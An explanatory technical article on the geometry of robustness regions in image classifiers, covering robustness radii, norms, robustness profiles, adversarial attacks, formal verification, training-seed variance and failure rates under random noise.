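# The shape of robustness regions in neural networks and reliability under distribution shift

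## What a robustness region is, and what narrow and wide mean

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might label a photograph "cat" or a chest X-ray "pneumonia". Its developers fit it to training data, a large set of examples with known answers, and then use it on new inputs. The new inputs always differ somewhat from the training data, for example because the light changes, a lens gets dirty, or a hospital buys a new scanner. A classifier is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct despite such changes.

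Much of the research on robustness studies the geometry of the region around a correctly classified input in which the classifier's answer stays the same. The region's extent determines which small changes to the input the classifier can withstand. Some classifiers are right about nearly every unaltered input but have very little room around each one, while others make more mistakes on unaltered inputs but have more room around those they get right. It is harder to tell whether that difference predicts reliability once the data have changed, and asking the question properly requires definitions of "region", "narrow" and "wide".

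### Classifiers and decision regions

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, or 3,072 numbers in all, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Each picture is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a classifier assigns a label to each point in that space. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes how a network computes the label. Its last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function then divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive values that add up to 1. The class with the highest value is the network's answer, and that value is the network's confidence. This calculation does not guarantee that answers with confidence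 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

The classifier gives every point a label, which divides the whole space into decision regions, one per label, that meet at decision boundaries. For image networks, these regions seem to be large and in one piece. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) searched CaffeNet, an early image network, for paths between images with the same label that never left the region. They tried 1,000 pairs in each of three set-ups and always found a path. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) joined four same-label images in a loop and checked whether a surface across the loop could stay inside the region. At the resolution they tested, it could for all 6,000 loops they tried on six classifiers, which is evidence against holes in the regions.

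A decision region is too broad to define robustness, because it can include inputs that the model labels incorrectly. In one of the CaffeNet set-ups, an endpoint was a picture of something else that the researchers had altered until the network gave it the target label. In another, it was altered random noise. The robustness region of an input is the smaller, connected set of inputs around it on which the model keeps the same *correct* answer. "Connected" means that gradual changes can lead from the original input to any other member without leaving the set.

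### Distance, radius and adversarial examples

The radius of an input is the distance from it to the nearest point where the model's answer becomes wrong. If the model is wrong about the unaltered input, the radius is zero. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) calls this radius the critical epsilon and lists "adversarial radius" and "maximum perturbation bound" as alternatives. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) calls it the "local robustness radius".

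Measuring distance requires a norm, which is a formula for the length of a change. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single number. Which of two changes is bigger can depend on the norm. If every number in a CIFAR-10 picture moves by 8/255, eight steps on the usual brightness scale, the change has an L∞ length of 0.031 and an L2 length of 1.74. If only one number moves, by 0.5, both lengths are 0.5, so this change is bigger in L∞ but smaller in L2. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) points out that the L2 length always lies between the L∞ length and √d times the L∞ length, where d is how many numbers the input has. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so the two lengths can differ by a factor of about 55, and a radius means very little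 unless its norm is given.

The data also limit the radius. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the smallest distance between two examples of different classes. In L∞ it was 0.88 for MNIST handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. The point halfway between two such examples can have only one label, which is wrong for at least one of them, so no classifier can give both a radius of more than half the distance. A radius of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable target for digits but impossible for some of the traffic signs.

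Most radii fall far below any such ceiling. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier wrong. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that one can find such a change for virtually any image and any standard network, and that it is often too slight for a person to notice. They distinguish the smallest change that crosses the boundary, whose length is the radius, from the change within a fixed distance ε that most increases the loss, which measures how badly the network's output fits the true label. Adversarial training searches for this second kind of change to each training example and adjusts the network to do better on the altered example. This moves the boundary away from most inputs, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that it takes up to fifty times as much computation as ordinary training.

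### Corruptions and natural shifts

Data can also change without an adversary. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) mainly distinguish shifts made by modifying existing test images from shifts that come from new, unmodified images. The first group includes noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, JPEG compression and adversarial examples. The second includes ImageNetV2, a new collection made to reproduce the test set of ImageNet (the standard large benchmark of labelled photographs), and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

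A corruption is a shift that degrades an existing input without changing its true label. In a natural shift, new inputs come from other scenes, sources, times or populations. The difference matters for geometry because only a corrupted input, such as a foggy copy of a photograph, has an original from which to measure how far it has moved.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide distribution shifts more finely in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. They separate temporal shifts from other natural shifts and add label shift, a change in how common each label is. They use the term covariate shift when the inputs change but the probability of each label, given the input, does not. Of the 26 papers they surveyed on choosing test inputs for neural networks, 11 covered adversarial shifts, 8 covered corruptions and 2 covered natural shifts.

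### The robustness profile, and models A and B

A radius belongs to one input. To describe a whole model one needs the spread of radii over many inputs, and the robustness profile S(r) supplies it:

S(r) = the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly everywhere within distance r.

At r = 0, S(r) is ordinary accuracy. The requirement gets stricter as r grows, so S(r) never rises. The robustness curve of Göpfert and colleagues plots the share of inputs that fail, 1 − S(r). They also define a margin curve, which counts the inputs near a decision boundary whether or not the model classifies them correctly. A model that is often wrong can therefore look excellent on a margin curve, but its errors lower S(r) from r = 0 onward.

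Two kinds of profile often come up in arguments about reliability. A *sharp and narrow* profile starts high at r = 0 and falls steeply within a short distance. A *wide and shallow* profile starts lower and falls slowly over a longer distance. These names have no standard definition in the literature, and other papers use the same words differently. For example, Zhu, Liu and colleagues study robustness in "wide and narrow, deep and shallow" networks, where the words describe the number of units per layer and the number of layers.

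Two hypothetical models illustrate the contrast, with distances measured in L2. Model A is sharp and narrow, with S(r) = 0.95(1 − 2r) up to r = 0.5 and zero beyond. Model B is wide and shallow, with S(r) = 0.80(1 − r/2) up to r = 2 and zero beyond.

| Distance r | Model A (sharp and narrow) | Model B (wide and shallow) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.64 |

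The lines cross where 0.95 − 1.9r = 0.80 − 0.4r, which gives r = 0.1, and B is higher than A beyond that distance. Straight lines make the radii easy to read off, though real profiles are not straight. Among the inputs that A gets right, the radii are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. For B, they range evenly from 0 to 2, with an average of 1.

Testing both models only at r = 0.1 would make them look equally robust, and single-distance tests are common. Of the 22 conference papers on adversarial robustness from 2019 and 2020 that Risse and colleagues reviewed, 12 gave results for only one distance. Bosman and colleagues object that a single figure also hides what happens beyond that distance. Two networks can have the same score at ε, but one may fail on most inputs just past ε while the other does so only at much larger distances. An average radius, by contrast, puts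 B far ahead of A and hides that A is the better model when inputs hardly change.

Crossings happen in real networks too. Risse and colleagues attacked several CIFAR-10 classifiers at three L∞ distances. At 1/255, an adversarially trained network withstood the attack on 62% of test images, and a network trained with Wong and Kolter's robust loss withstood it on 57%. At 4/255 the order reversed, with 32% for the first network and 43% for the second, and at 8/255 the figures were 8% and 27%. They also proved that for any two finite sets of distances with none in common, one can construct data and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every distance in the first set and the other is more robust at every distance in the second.

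The choice of norm can also change the profile. Göpfert and colleagues showed that for a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, switching norms only stretches or squeezes the profile. With a curved boundary, the profile's shape can change too. In their example, every data point lies at L2 distance 1 from a parabolic boundary, so the L2 profile drops from one to zero in a single step, while the L∞ profile for the same model and points falls in several steps. Even with the norm fixed, a measured profile depends on how thoroughly one searches for failures. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked one image network at a fixed L2 distance of 0.25. When they raised the number of search steps from 10 to 200, the share of correctly classified images that survived fell from 60.1% to 8.4%.

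### Four things that "shape" can mean

S(r) describes the distance to the edge of a robustness region. People often use "shape" to mean other properties of the region, and two models with identical S(r) profiles can differ in all of them.

The radius doesn't show how much of the neighbourhood fails. Two inputs can both have a radius of 0.1, yet within a distance of 0.4, the network may be wrong on only a thin sliver of the neighbourhood for one input and on half of it for the other. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) makes the same point about directions, since being robust in all but a few of them is very different from being robust in half. The failure share measures this difference as the probability that a random perturbation from a stated distribution makes the answer wrong. It can be tiny even at distances far too large for worst-case robustness.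 For a small CIFAR-10 network in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the distance within which a verifier could rule out every failure was mostly below 2. At a distance of 18.49, the failure share was still no more than one in a thousand for about 70% of the inputs.

A region can extend far in one direction and very little in another, and the radius measures only the shortest distance to the edge. Fawzi and colleagues found that the boundary near natural images is almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. Different images share those few directions, and the networks are most sensitive along them. A region can therefore extend from one photograph to another and still have an edge very close to both. Swaminathan and Akgün also distinguish a region's overall extent from the local distance to its boundary.

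Two regions can have the same shape but differ in how the network's confidence varies inside them. In one, confidence may stay at 0.99 almost to the edge, while in the other it falls to 0.5 within a short distance of the input. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) defines regions directly by confidence, using superlevel sets, which contain all inputs to which the network assigns a given class with a probability of at least p. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, use the loss instead, and call a model robust at an input if no change up to a given size raises the loss by more than a set tolerance. A change that lowers confidence without changing the label can raise the loss beyond that tolerance, but it does not affect S(r).

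### Flatness in the weights

"Flat" and "sharp" have another use, which causes confusion. Researchers call a trained network flat, or say that it sits in a flat minimum, when small changes to its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, hardly alter the loss. A robustness region concerns changes to the *input*. In a linear model, which multiplies weights by inputs, increasing every input by one per cent has the same effect as increasing every weight by one per cent. The nonlinear layers of a real network break that equivalence. Walter and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, flatness in the weights of the last layer bounds how fast the loss can rise close to the input where it is measured, but not further away. They also found that adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to make the network give wrong answers, often lie in large flat regions where the network is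 very confident.

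## How far each region extends

A robustness profile summarises the radii of many inputs, and even one radius is hard to find because the nearest wrong answer can lie in any direction and an image has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers therefore look for upper and lower bounds on the radius. An attack that finds a wrong answer at some distance shows that the radius is no larger than that distance, and a proof that rules out every wrong answer within some distance shows that it is no smaller.

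*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) writes both tasks as formulas. Let F(x)[i] be the network's score for class i on input x, and let O(x) be the class with the highest score. The attacker's task is to find the smallest change v that alters the answer:

min ‖v‖∞ subject to O(x + v) ≠ O(x)

Given an input x of class i and a distance ε, the verifier must prove that F(x′)[i] − F(x′)[j] > 0 for every x′ within ε of x and every other class j. If the network classifies x correctly, the exact solution to the attacker's task is the radius, and the statement the verifier must prove is true for every ε below the radius and false for every ε above it.

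### Upper bounds from attacks

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change to an input that changes the network's label. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2016) is a well-known example. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, and a short formula gives the distance. Real boundaries curve, so DeepFool treats the boundary as flat near the current point, steps along the perpendicular, and repeats from the new point until the label changes.

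Other attacks search within a fixed distance ε of the original input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly takes small steps in a direction that raises the loss, and moves the input back within ε whenever it goes further. Running PGD with increasing values of ε also gives an upper bound, which is the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that neither kind of attack can show that its bound is tight. An attack may fail only because its search was too weak, so attacks tend to make a network look more robust than it is.

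Estimates of the radius can also be too high. Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER, a method that estimates a lower bound on the radius by sampling how fast a network's scores change near an input. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) reports that this estimate was often higher than a known upper bound, which is impossible for a true lower bound. A proof is needed to guarantee that no attack can succeed within a given radius.

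### Lower bounds from verification

Answering the verifier's question exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes two kinds of verifier. Some compute approximate bounds, which is fast but can leave the question unanswered. Complete verifiers always answer it if they run for long enough, but they need more computation.

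Most of the difficulty comes from the network's nonlinear units. The commonest is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If a ReLU's input keeps the same sign throughout the region under study, the unit behaves like a simple linear function. If the sign can vary, the unit is undecided. Complete verifiers usually deal with undecided units by branch and bound:

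1. Take the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The network is robust within ε if the margin stays above zero for every input within that distance.
2. Compute a floor under the margin. The verifier passes ranges of values through the layers, puts simple limits on each undecided unit, and arrives at a number that the margin cannot go below.
3. If the floor is above zero, the proof is finished. If it is not, look for an actual input with a wrong answer, since one such input disproves robustness.
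4. If neither attempt succeeds, pick an undecided unit and treat "its input is positive" and "its input is negative" as separate cases. Some verifiers split the range of inputs instead.
5. Repeat the calculation for each case until every floor is above zero, a wrong answer turns up, or time runs out.

Splitting helps, for example, in a tiny network with one input, x, and margin 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The margin reaches zero at x = 1 and x = −1, so the radius around x = 0 is 1. For ε = 0.8, a verifier that bounds each unit separately allows both to be as large as 0.8. Its lower bound on the margin is then 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is inconclusive. Splitting on the sign of x makes one of the two units zero in each case, which raises the lower bound to 0.2 and proves robustness at this distance. Without splitting, this method can't certify any distance of 0.5 or more, and 0.5 is only half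 the true radius.

The number of cases can double with each undecided unit, so 30 such units could require over a billion cases. Tighter lower bounds avoid most of that work. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with fast linear bounds on graphics processors, and it won the yearly verification competition from 2021 to 2025. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method that verifies the neighbourhoods of several inputs together to save work, but merging neighbourhoods can leave more units undecided.

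A proof also depends on the computer's arithmetic. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, cite a benchmark designed to expose rounding errors, on which verification tools gave wrong verdicts 3% of the time. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, instead gives a certificate that holds at a stated confidence level.

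### Searching for the radius

A verifier checks whether a network is robust within one given distance, ε. To find a radius, Bosman and colleagues used binary search, which works because a network that is robust within ε is also robust within every smaller distance. They searched over 200 values of ε from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002, and measured distance in L∞.

Suppose the true radius is 0.034. The search begins near the middle of the range, at 0.199, where the verifier finds a wrong answer, which rules out all larger radii. It finds wrong answers again at 0.099 and 0.049. At 0.023 it proves robustness, which rules out all smaller radii. It then finds a wrong answer at 0.035 and proves robustness at 0.029, 0.031 and 0.033. These eight queries place the radius between 0.033 and 0.035, and the lower number goes into the distribution.

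Time-outs make the measured radius less precise, and they are most common near the edge of the region. If the queries at 0.031 and 0.033 had both timed out, the search would have narrowed the radius only to between 0.029 and 0.035. Bosman and colleagues call the distance between the largest proven value and the smallest known failure the verification gap. They always record the largest proven value, so their distributions may understate the true radii.

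Ordinary binary search also has to finish each query before choosing the next, and here a single query could take an hour. k-binary search runs k queries at once. With k = 2, it cuts the remaining range into three equal parts and tests both dividing points. A proof of robustness at the larger ε also covers the smaller one, so the program cancels the smaller query. It likewise cancels the larger query if it finds an input that the network misclassifies at the smaller ε. If one query finishes without settling the other, the program starts a new query at the middle of the remaining range.

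The averages below are for one image and one network, over the training images of 12 networks.

| Queries run at once (k) | Queries per radius | Waiting time (hours) | Processor time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 22.5 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

Every setting produced the same radii. The theory behind k-binary search assumes at most one missing answer per search, but the average here was 1.68, partly because queries also ran out of memory. Bosman and colleagues chose k = 2 for their main experiments. Of 2,301 network-image pairs, only 61 had an unresolved query between the largest proven value and the smallest known failure.

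### The radii of twelve digit classifiers

The 12 networks were conventionally trained, fully connected classifiers of MNIST handwritten digits, with test accuracy from 75.7% to 99.6%. For each network, Bosman and colleagues measured the radius around each correctly classified image among the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. The networks' average proven radius on test images ranged from 0.027 to 0.068.

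Two of the networks differ in much the same way as the hypothetical models A and B. The one called "net" classified 99 of the 100 training images correctly, and all 99 withstood any change of up to 0.012. The one called "relu_4_1024" classified 93 correctly, and 93% of those withstood the same change. At 0.04 the order reversed, with 49% for net and 66% for relu_4_1024. These percentages leave out images that the network got wrong from the start. Multiplying by the share of correct answers puts them back and gives S(r):

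| Distance r | net | relu_4_1024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 0.012 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

So net has a sharper, narrower profile than relu_4_1024. Weak attacks cannot have produced the crossing, because these figures come from proofs.

Bosman and colleagues also looked for a common form among the distributions, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. At the 5% level, the test did not reject a log-normal distribution for 11 of the 12 networks. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, which gives many moderate values and a long tail of large ones.

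That is weaker than showing that the radii are log-normal, because a test on about 100 values can detect only large departures. When the researchers measured 400 more training images on five of the networks, the test did reject the log-normal form. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples of values on a grid. We would also expect this result if the log-normal curve were only a good approximation. The larger and smaller samples did not differ significantly, so the measured distributions seem stable.

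The radii of training images and test images did not differ significantly for any of the 12 networks. A difference was plausible, because training could have pushed the boundary away from the training images in particular. The result suggests that a profile measured on one sample of digits will hold for another sample from the same source. It does not test distribution shift, because MNIST's training and test images come from the same collection, and none of the test images were blurred, foreign or newer.

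A radius depends on both the image and the network. To see whether the same images were easy to disturb in different networks, Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by radius for each network and compared the rankings. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.55 across pairs of networks on training images and 0.39 on test images. Two networks with similar distributions of radii can therefore be fragile on quite different test images.

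### Adversarial training and the limits of proof

Adversarial training increased the radii across the entire test set, not only for the most fragile images. Before it, relu_4_1024 had an average radius of about 0.07 and an accuracy of 94.1%. Training against single-step attacks of size 0.2 raised the average radius to 0.22 and the accuracy to 97.8%. Training against PGD attacks of size 0.3 raised the average radius to 0.29 but lowered accuracy to 78.2%.

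Adversarial training also changed the form of the distribution. On test images, the log-normal curve no longer fitted either of the two fully connected MNIST architectures after either kind of adversarial training, whereas it fitted some networks for German traffic signs only after adversarial training. Not all neural networks follow a log-normal distribution, so anyone who extrapolates from the curve has to check first that it fits.

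More robust networks were also harder to verify. For the least accurate MNIST network, the number of timed-out queries rose by a factor of 69 after single-step training and 59 after PGD training. For many CIFAR-10 photographs, the verifier could not settle a single query. With one fully connected network, this happened for 30% of the test images after standard training and 62% after PGD training. Bosman and colleagues excluded the CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis.

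The results for traffic signs were less extreme but still imprecise. For one PGD-trained convolutional network, a type that scans an image with small filters, every test image had unresolved queries near the edge of its robustness region. The average gap between the radius proven safe and the radius known to fail was 0.048, which is larger than the perturbation the network was trained to withstand (8/255, or about 0.031). Exact profiles are thus available for small digit classifiers, but for larger networks the two bounds can be too far apart to show the profile's shape. Bosman and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks.

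### Why one distance is not enough

Robust accuracy, the usual single-distance score, is the value of S(r) at one chosen ε. A log-normal example shows how much that one point can hide. If the radii have median m, and their logarithms have standard deviation s, then

share of radii above ε = 1 − Φ((ln ε − ln m) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell-shaped distribution. Take two networks with equal accuracy on unaltered inputs and a median radius of 0.02. One has s = 0.5 and the other has s = 1.0. The table gives the share of correctly classified inputs that remain safe.

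| Distance ε | s = 0.5 | s = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 76% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 18% |

A test at 0.02 would show no difference between the two networks. At 0.01, the second network fails on three times as many inputs as the first, but at 0.05 it keeps more than five times as many safe.

Other single numbers have the same weakness. The average radius favours the second network, at 0.033 against 0.023 for the first. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose choosing a tolerable failure rate and reporting the largest distance at which the network stays within it. With a tolerance of 5%, this robustness margin favours the first network, at 0.0088 against 0.0039 for the second. The measure suits someone who knows how many failures are acceptable but not how large the changes will be, although it ignores how the network behaves at larger distances.

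Kielhöfer and colleagues also examined how many radii one has to measure. When they assumed that the radii follow a log-normal distribution, about 100 were enough to identify the more robust of two networks reliably. Without that assumption it took at least 200, and with fewer than 20 the estimate varied too much to be useful. Each radius takes several processor hours to measure, so the assumption saves considerable computation, but how reliable the smaller sample is depends on how well the log-normal distribution fits.

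### How much depends on the training seed

Training a network involves random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, stopping each once it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set. They ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per query.

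The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, the share of images with a robustness proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Le and Cao compared this with 11 papers that reported gains in certified robustness. Each paper's largest gain was between 2 and 10 points, and none gave a confidence interval.

The steepness of the profile accounts for some of this spread. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. Shifting a network's profile by 0.001 along the distance axis would therefore change its score at 0.007 by about as much as the reported standard deviation of 28.9 points. The seeds may have changed the typical radius by roughly a seventh, which is substantial but less than the spread in scores suggests. A missing proof can also mean that the verifier ran out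 of time, so some of the variation may reflect how hard each network is to verify. Whatever the cause, a small gain at one distance from one training run is poor evidence that a method works.

The researchers repeated the experiment with networks that classified images of the surface of Mars by whether the images showed frost. The standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and between 4.9 and 11.8 points for certified robustness, depending on ε.

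Training networks from several seeds and keeping the most robust one helps only if its advantage holds on other images. To test this, Le and Cao split each set of 100 test images in half and correlated the networks' scores on the two halves. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966 at every distance. On the Mars images it ranged from 0.311 to 0.834. With only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.311 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the Mars result is too uncertain to show that the advantage disappears. Both halves came from the same test set, so the experiment did not cover shifted data. If the advantage can fail to hold within one test set, there is no reason to expect it to hold better under distribution shift.

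### Average distance and the size of the network

Measuring many radii shows how robust a given network is, but not how robust a network of its size could be. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second question using class stability, the average L2 distance from an input to the nearest point with a different label.

Class stability is similar to the area under the robustness profile, but like a margin curve, it doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are right. The area under the profile equals the average radius when wrongly classified inputs count as zero, which is about 0.24 for model A and 0.80 for model B.

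The main theorem applies to classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly even though some labels are noisy. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of dimensions and p the number of parameters. When d is large and p is at least n, class stability is at most a constant times √(p/(nd)). If p is about equal to n, this limit is proportional to 1/√d, which is very small for images. For the limit not to shrink as d grows, p must be on the order of n × d. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, n × d is about 154 million.

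This figure is only a rough guide to scale because the theorem does not specify its constants. The theorem also assumes isoperimetry, which roughly means that any slowly varying function takes nearly the same value on almost all of the data. If real images occupy far fewer dimensions than their pixel count suggests, the required number of parameters falls accordingly. Under the theorem, a stable classifier needs many parameters, but having them does not guarantee stability.

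Von Berg and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy. Class stability rose with width, following the same general trend as test accuracy, and eventually levelled off on CIFAR-10. They estimated each input's distance to the decision boundary by increasing the size of an attack until the label changed, so the results are averages of upper bounds. Part of the rise in stability might come from the attack working less well on wider networks. The researchers state that their results give no explicit bounds on error under distribution shift, since the theory assumes that training and test data come from the same source.

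### How failures accumulate as the budget grows

An average radius does not show where on the profile the failures occur. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Cheng-Chao Huang, 2026) examines how quickly they accumulate. It defines a field over the data, the "escape energy", whose value at each data point is the smallest budget that can move the point to the edge of the region where its label holds. This value equals the radius when the budget is an ordinary norm and the change can be in any direction.

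The vulnerable mass at budget δ is the share of data points whose escape energy is at most δ. If one considers only correctly classified points, it equals 1 − S(δ)/S(0). Huang assumes that the data lie on a surface of m dimensions and examines how much mass becomes vulnerable when the budget rises from δ to δ + t. For small t, each part of the surface contributes an amount proportional to

t^γ, with γ = (m − k)/β

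Here k is the number of directions along which the escape energy stays constant, and β describes how the energy rises in the remaining directions. A β of 1 means the energy rises at a constant rate, and a larger β means the rise starts gently.

Two cases on a two-dimensional surface illustrate the formula. Suppose the escape energy equals δ along a line and rises steadily to one side. Raising the budget to t above δ exposes a strip whose width is proportional to t, so doubling t doubles the newly vulnerable mass. If the escape energy instead equals δ at a single point and rises steadily all around it, the exposed area is a disc, and doubling t quadruples the mass. A larger β lowers the exponent, so more of the mass becomes vulnerable immediately above δ. The straight profiles of models A and B correspond to γ = 1 throughout. Real profiles can bend because different parts of the data have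 different exponents.

The theory may also explain the gap between upper and lower bounds. An attack follows local information, such as the slope of the loss, which may point away from the shortest way out of the region. The attack may then succeed only at a distance well above the escape energy, or fail altogether. A verifier cannot certify a piece of the input space that contains both safe and unsafe points, so where the two are closely interleaved, it has to keep splitting the space into smaller pieces.

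Huang describes the theory as structural rather than algorithmic. The growth law depends on regularity assumptions about the data and the boundary, and using it to predict a real network's profile would require estimates of k and β for each part of the data. Huang also cautions that in very large networks the local patterns may change with small changes of scale or context. If so, growth measured around one budget would poorly predict growth around another.

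## How much of a neighbourhood fails

An adversary needs only one wrong answer near an input, and the radius is the distance to the nearest one. The change a dirty lens or a noisy sensor makes to an image is closer to a random draw than a targeted search. The relevant measure is then the failure share, which is how common wrong answers are in the neighbourhood.

### Radius and failure share

Write f(x) for the label that a model gives to input x, y for the correct label, and v for the random perturbation. Then

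failure share at x = P(f(x + v) ≠ y)

The result depends on the distribution of v. Two common choices are Gaussian noise, which adds an independent draw from a bell curve to each number in the input, and uniform noise, which draws each change evenly from a range such as −0.03 to 0.03. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "probabilistic robustness" for the probability that the answer stays correct, which is one minus the failure share. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* uses "adversarial density" for the fraction of inputs around a given input that the model gets wrong.

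A larger robustness radius, the distance from an input to its nearest failure, can occur with a larger share of failures in the neighbourhood. *Scalable Quantitative Verification* illustrates this with two classifiers and a disc of possible changes around one input. The first classifier's nearest failure is farther away than the second's, but the first is wrong on most of the disc and the second is right on most of it. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, would label the input correctly with the second classifier and incorrectly with the first.

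*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* argues that most applications can accept some risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of failure is below a threshold. Its example is a network that classifies objects in a car's path. Such a network is unlikely to be perfectly robust, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe to use. The paper concedes that the distance to the closest failure may matter more against an effective adversary, who can exploit failures that are too rare for random sampling to find.

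### Gaussian noise and a flat boundary

If the boundary is flat, the radius exactly determines the share of noisy inputs that fail at a given noise level. Let r be the L2 distance from the input to the boundary, and suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation s is added to each of the d coordinates. Let n be the unit vector pointing from the input to the nearest point on the boundary.

1. The noisy input lands on the wrong side if the noise moves it by more than r in the direction of n, which means that n₁v₁ + … + n_d v_d > r.
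2. A sum of independent Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, and the variance of this one is s²(n₁² + … + n_d²). The sum in brackets is 1 because n has length 1, so the standard deviation is s.
3. The probability that a Gaussian variable with mean zero and standard deviation s exceeds r is Φ(−r/s), where Φ is again the cumulative curve of the standard bell-shaped distribution.

failure share = Φ(−r/s)

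The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions d, but the length of the noise does depend on it and is typically about s√d. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 coordinates, with r = 0.5 and s = 0.2, the noise is about 11.1 long, or 22 times the radius. The failure share is still only Φ(−2.5), or 0.6%, because nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary. The boundary can therefore be close to the picture in the worst direction while almost every random change, even a much longer one, stays inside the region.

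In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues used the formula in reverse, to predict the radius from the error rate in noise. If a linear model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at s = 0.1, its boundary must be about 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise would be about 0.17 in three dimensions, less than the distance to the boundary, but it is 5.54 for CIFAR-10, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Ford and colleagues concluded that a strange boundary isn't needed to explain adversarial examples, because they are roughly where the error rate in noise predicts.

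The formula also shows how the hypothetical models A and B would compare in noise. Suppose that each input they classify correctly faces one flat boundary at its radius, and count the inputs they get wrong at the start as wrong throughout. Averaging Φ(−r/s) over each model's radii gives its accuracy in noise:

| s | Typical length of the noise | Model A (sharp and narrow) | Model B (wide and shallow) |
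|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 87% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 11.1 | 80% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 16.6 | 73% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 65% | 72% |

B becomes more accurate than A once an adversary can move an image by 0.1, but in random noise this happens only at about s = 0.26, when the noise has a length of 14. An adversary who can move an image by 0.5 can always fool A, yet A still classifies 80% of images correctly in random noise 22 times that long. The calculation ignores the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, but it shows that a model with worse radii can be the better choice if the only threat is moderate random noise.

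### When the boundary curves

Curvature can make the formula underestimate or overestimate the failure share. If the robustness region is a ball of radius 0.5 around the input, the nearest error is as far away as before, but noise of length 11.1 almost always lands outside the ball, so the failure share is close to 100%. If the wrong answers instead fill only a small ball whose nearest point is 0.5 away, random noise will almost never hit it.

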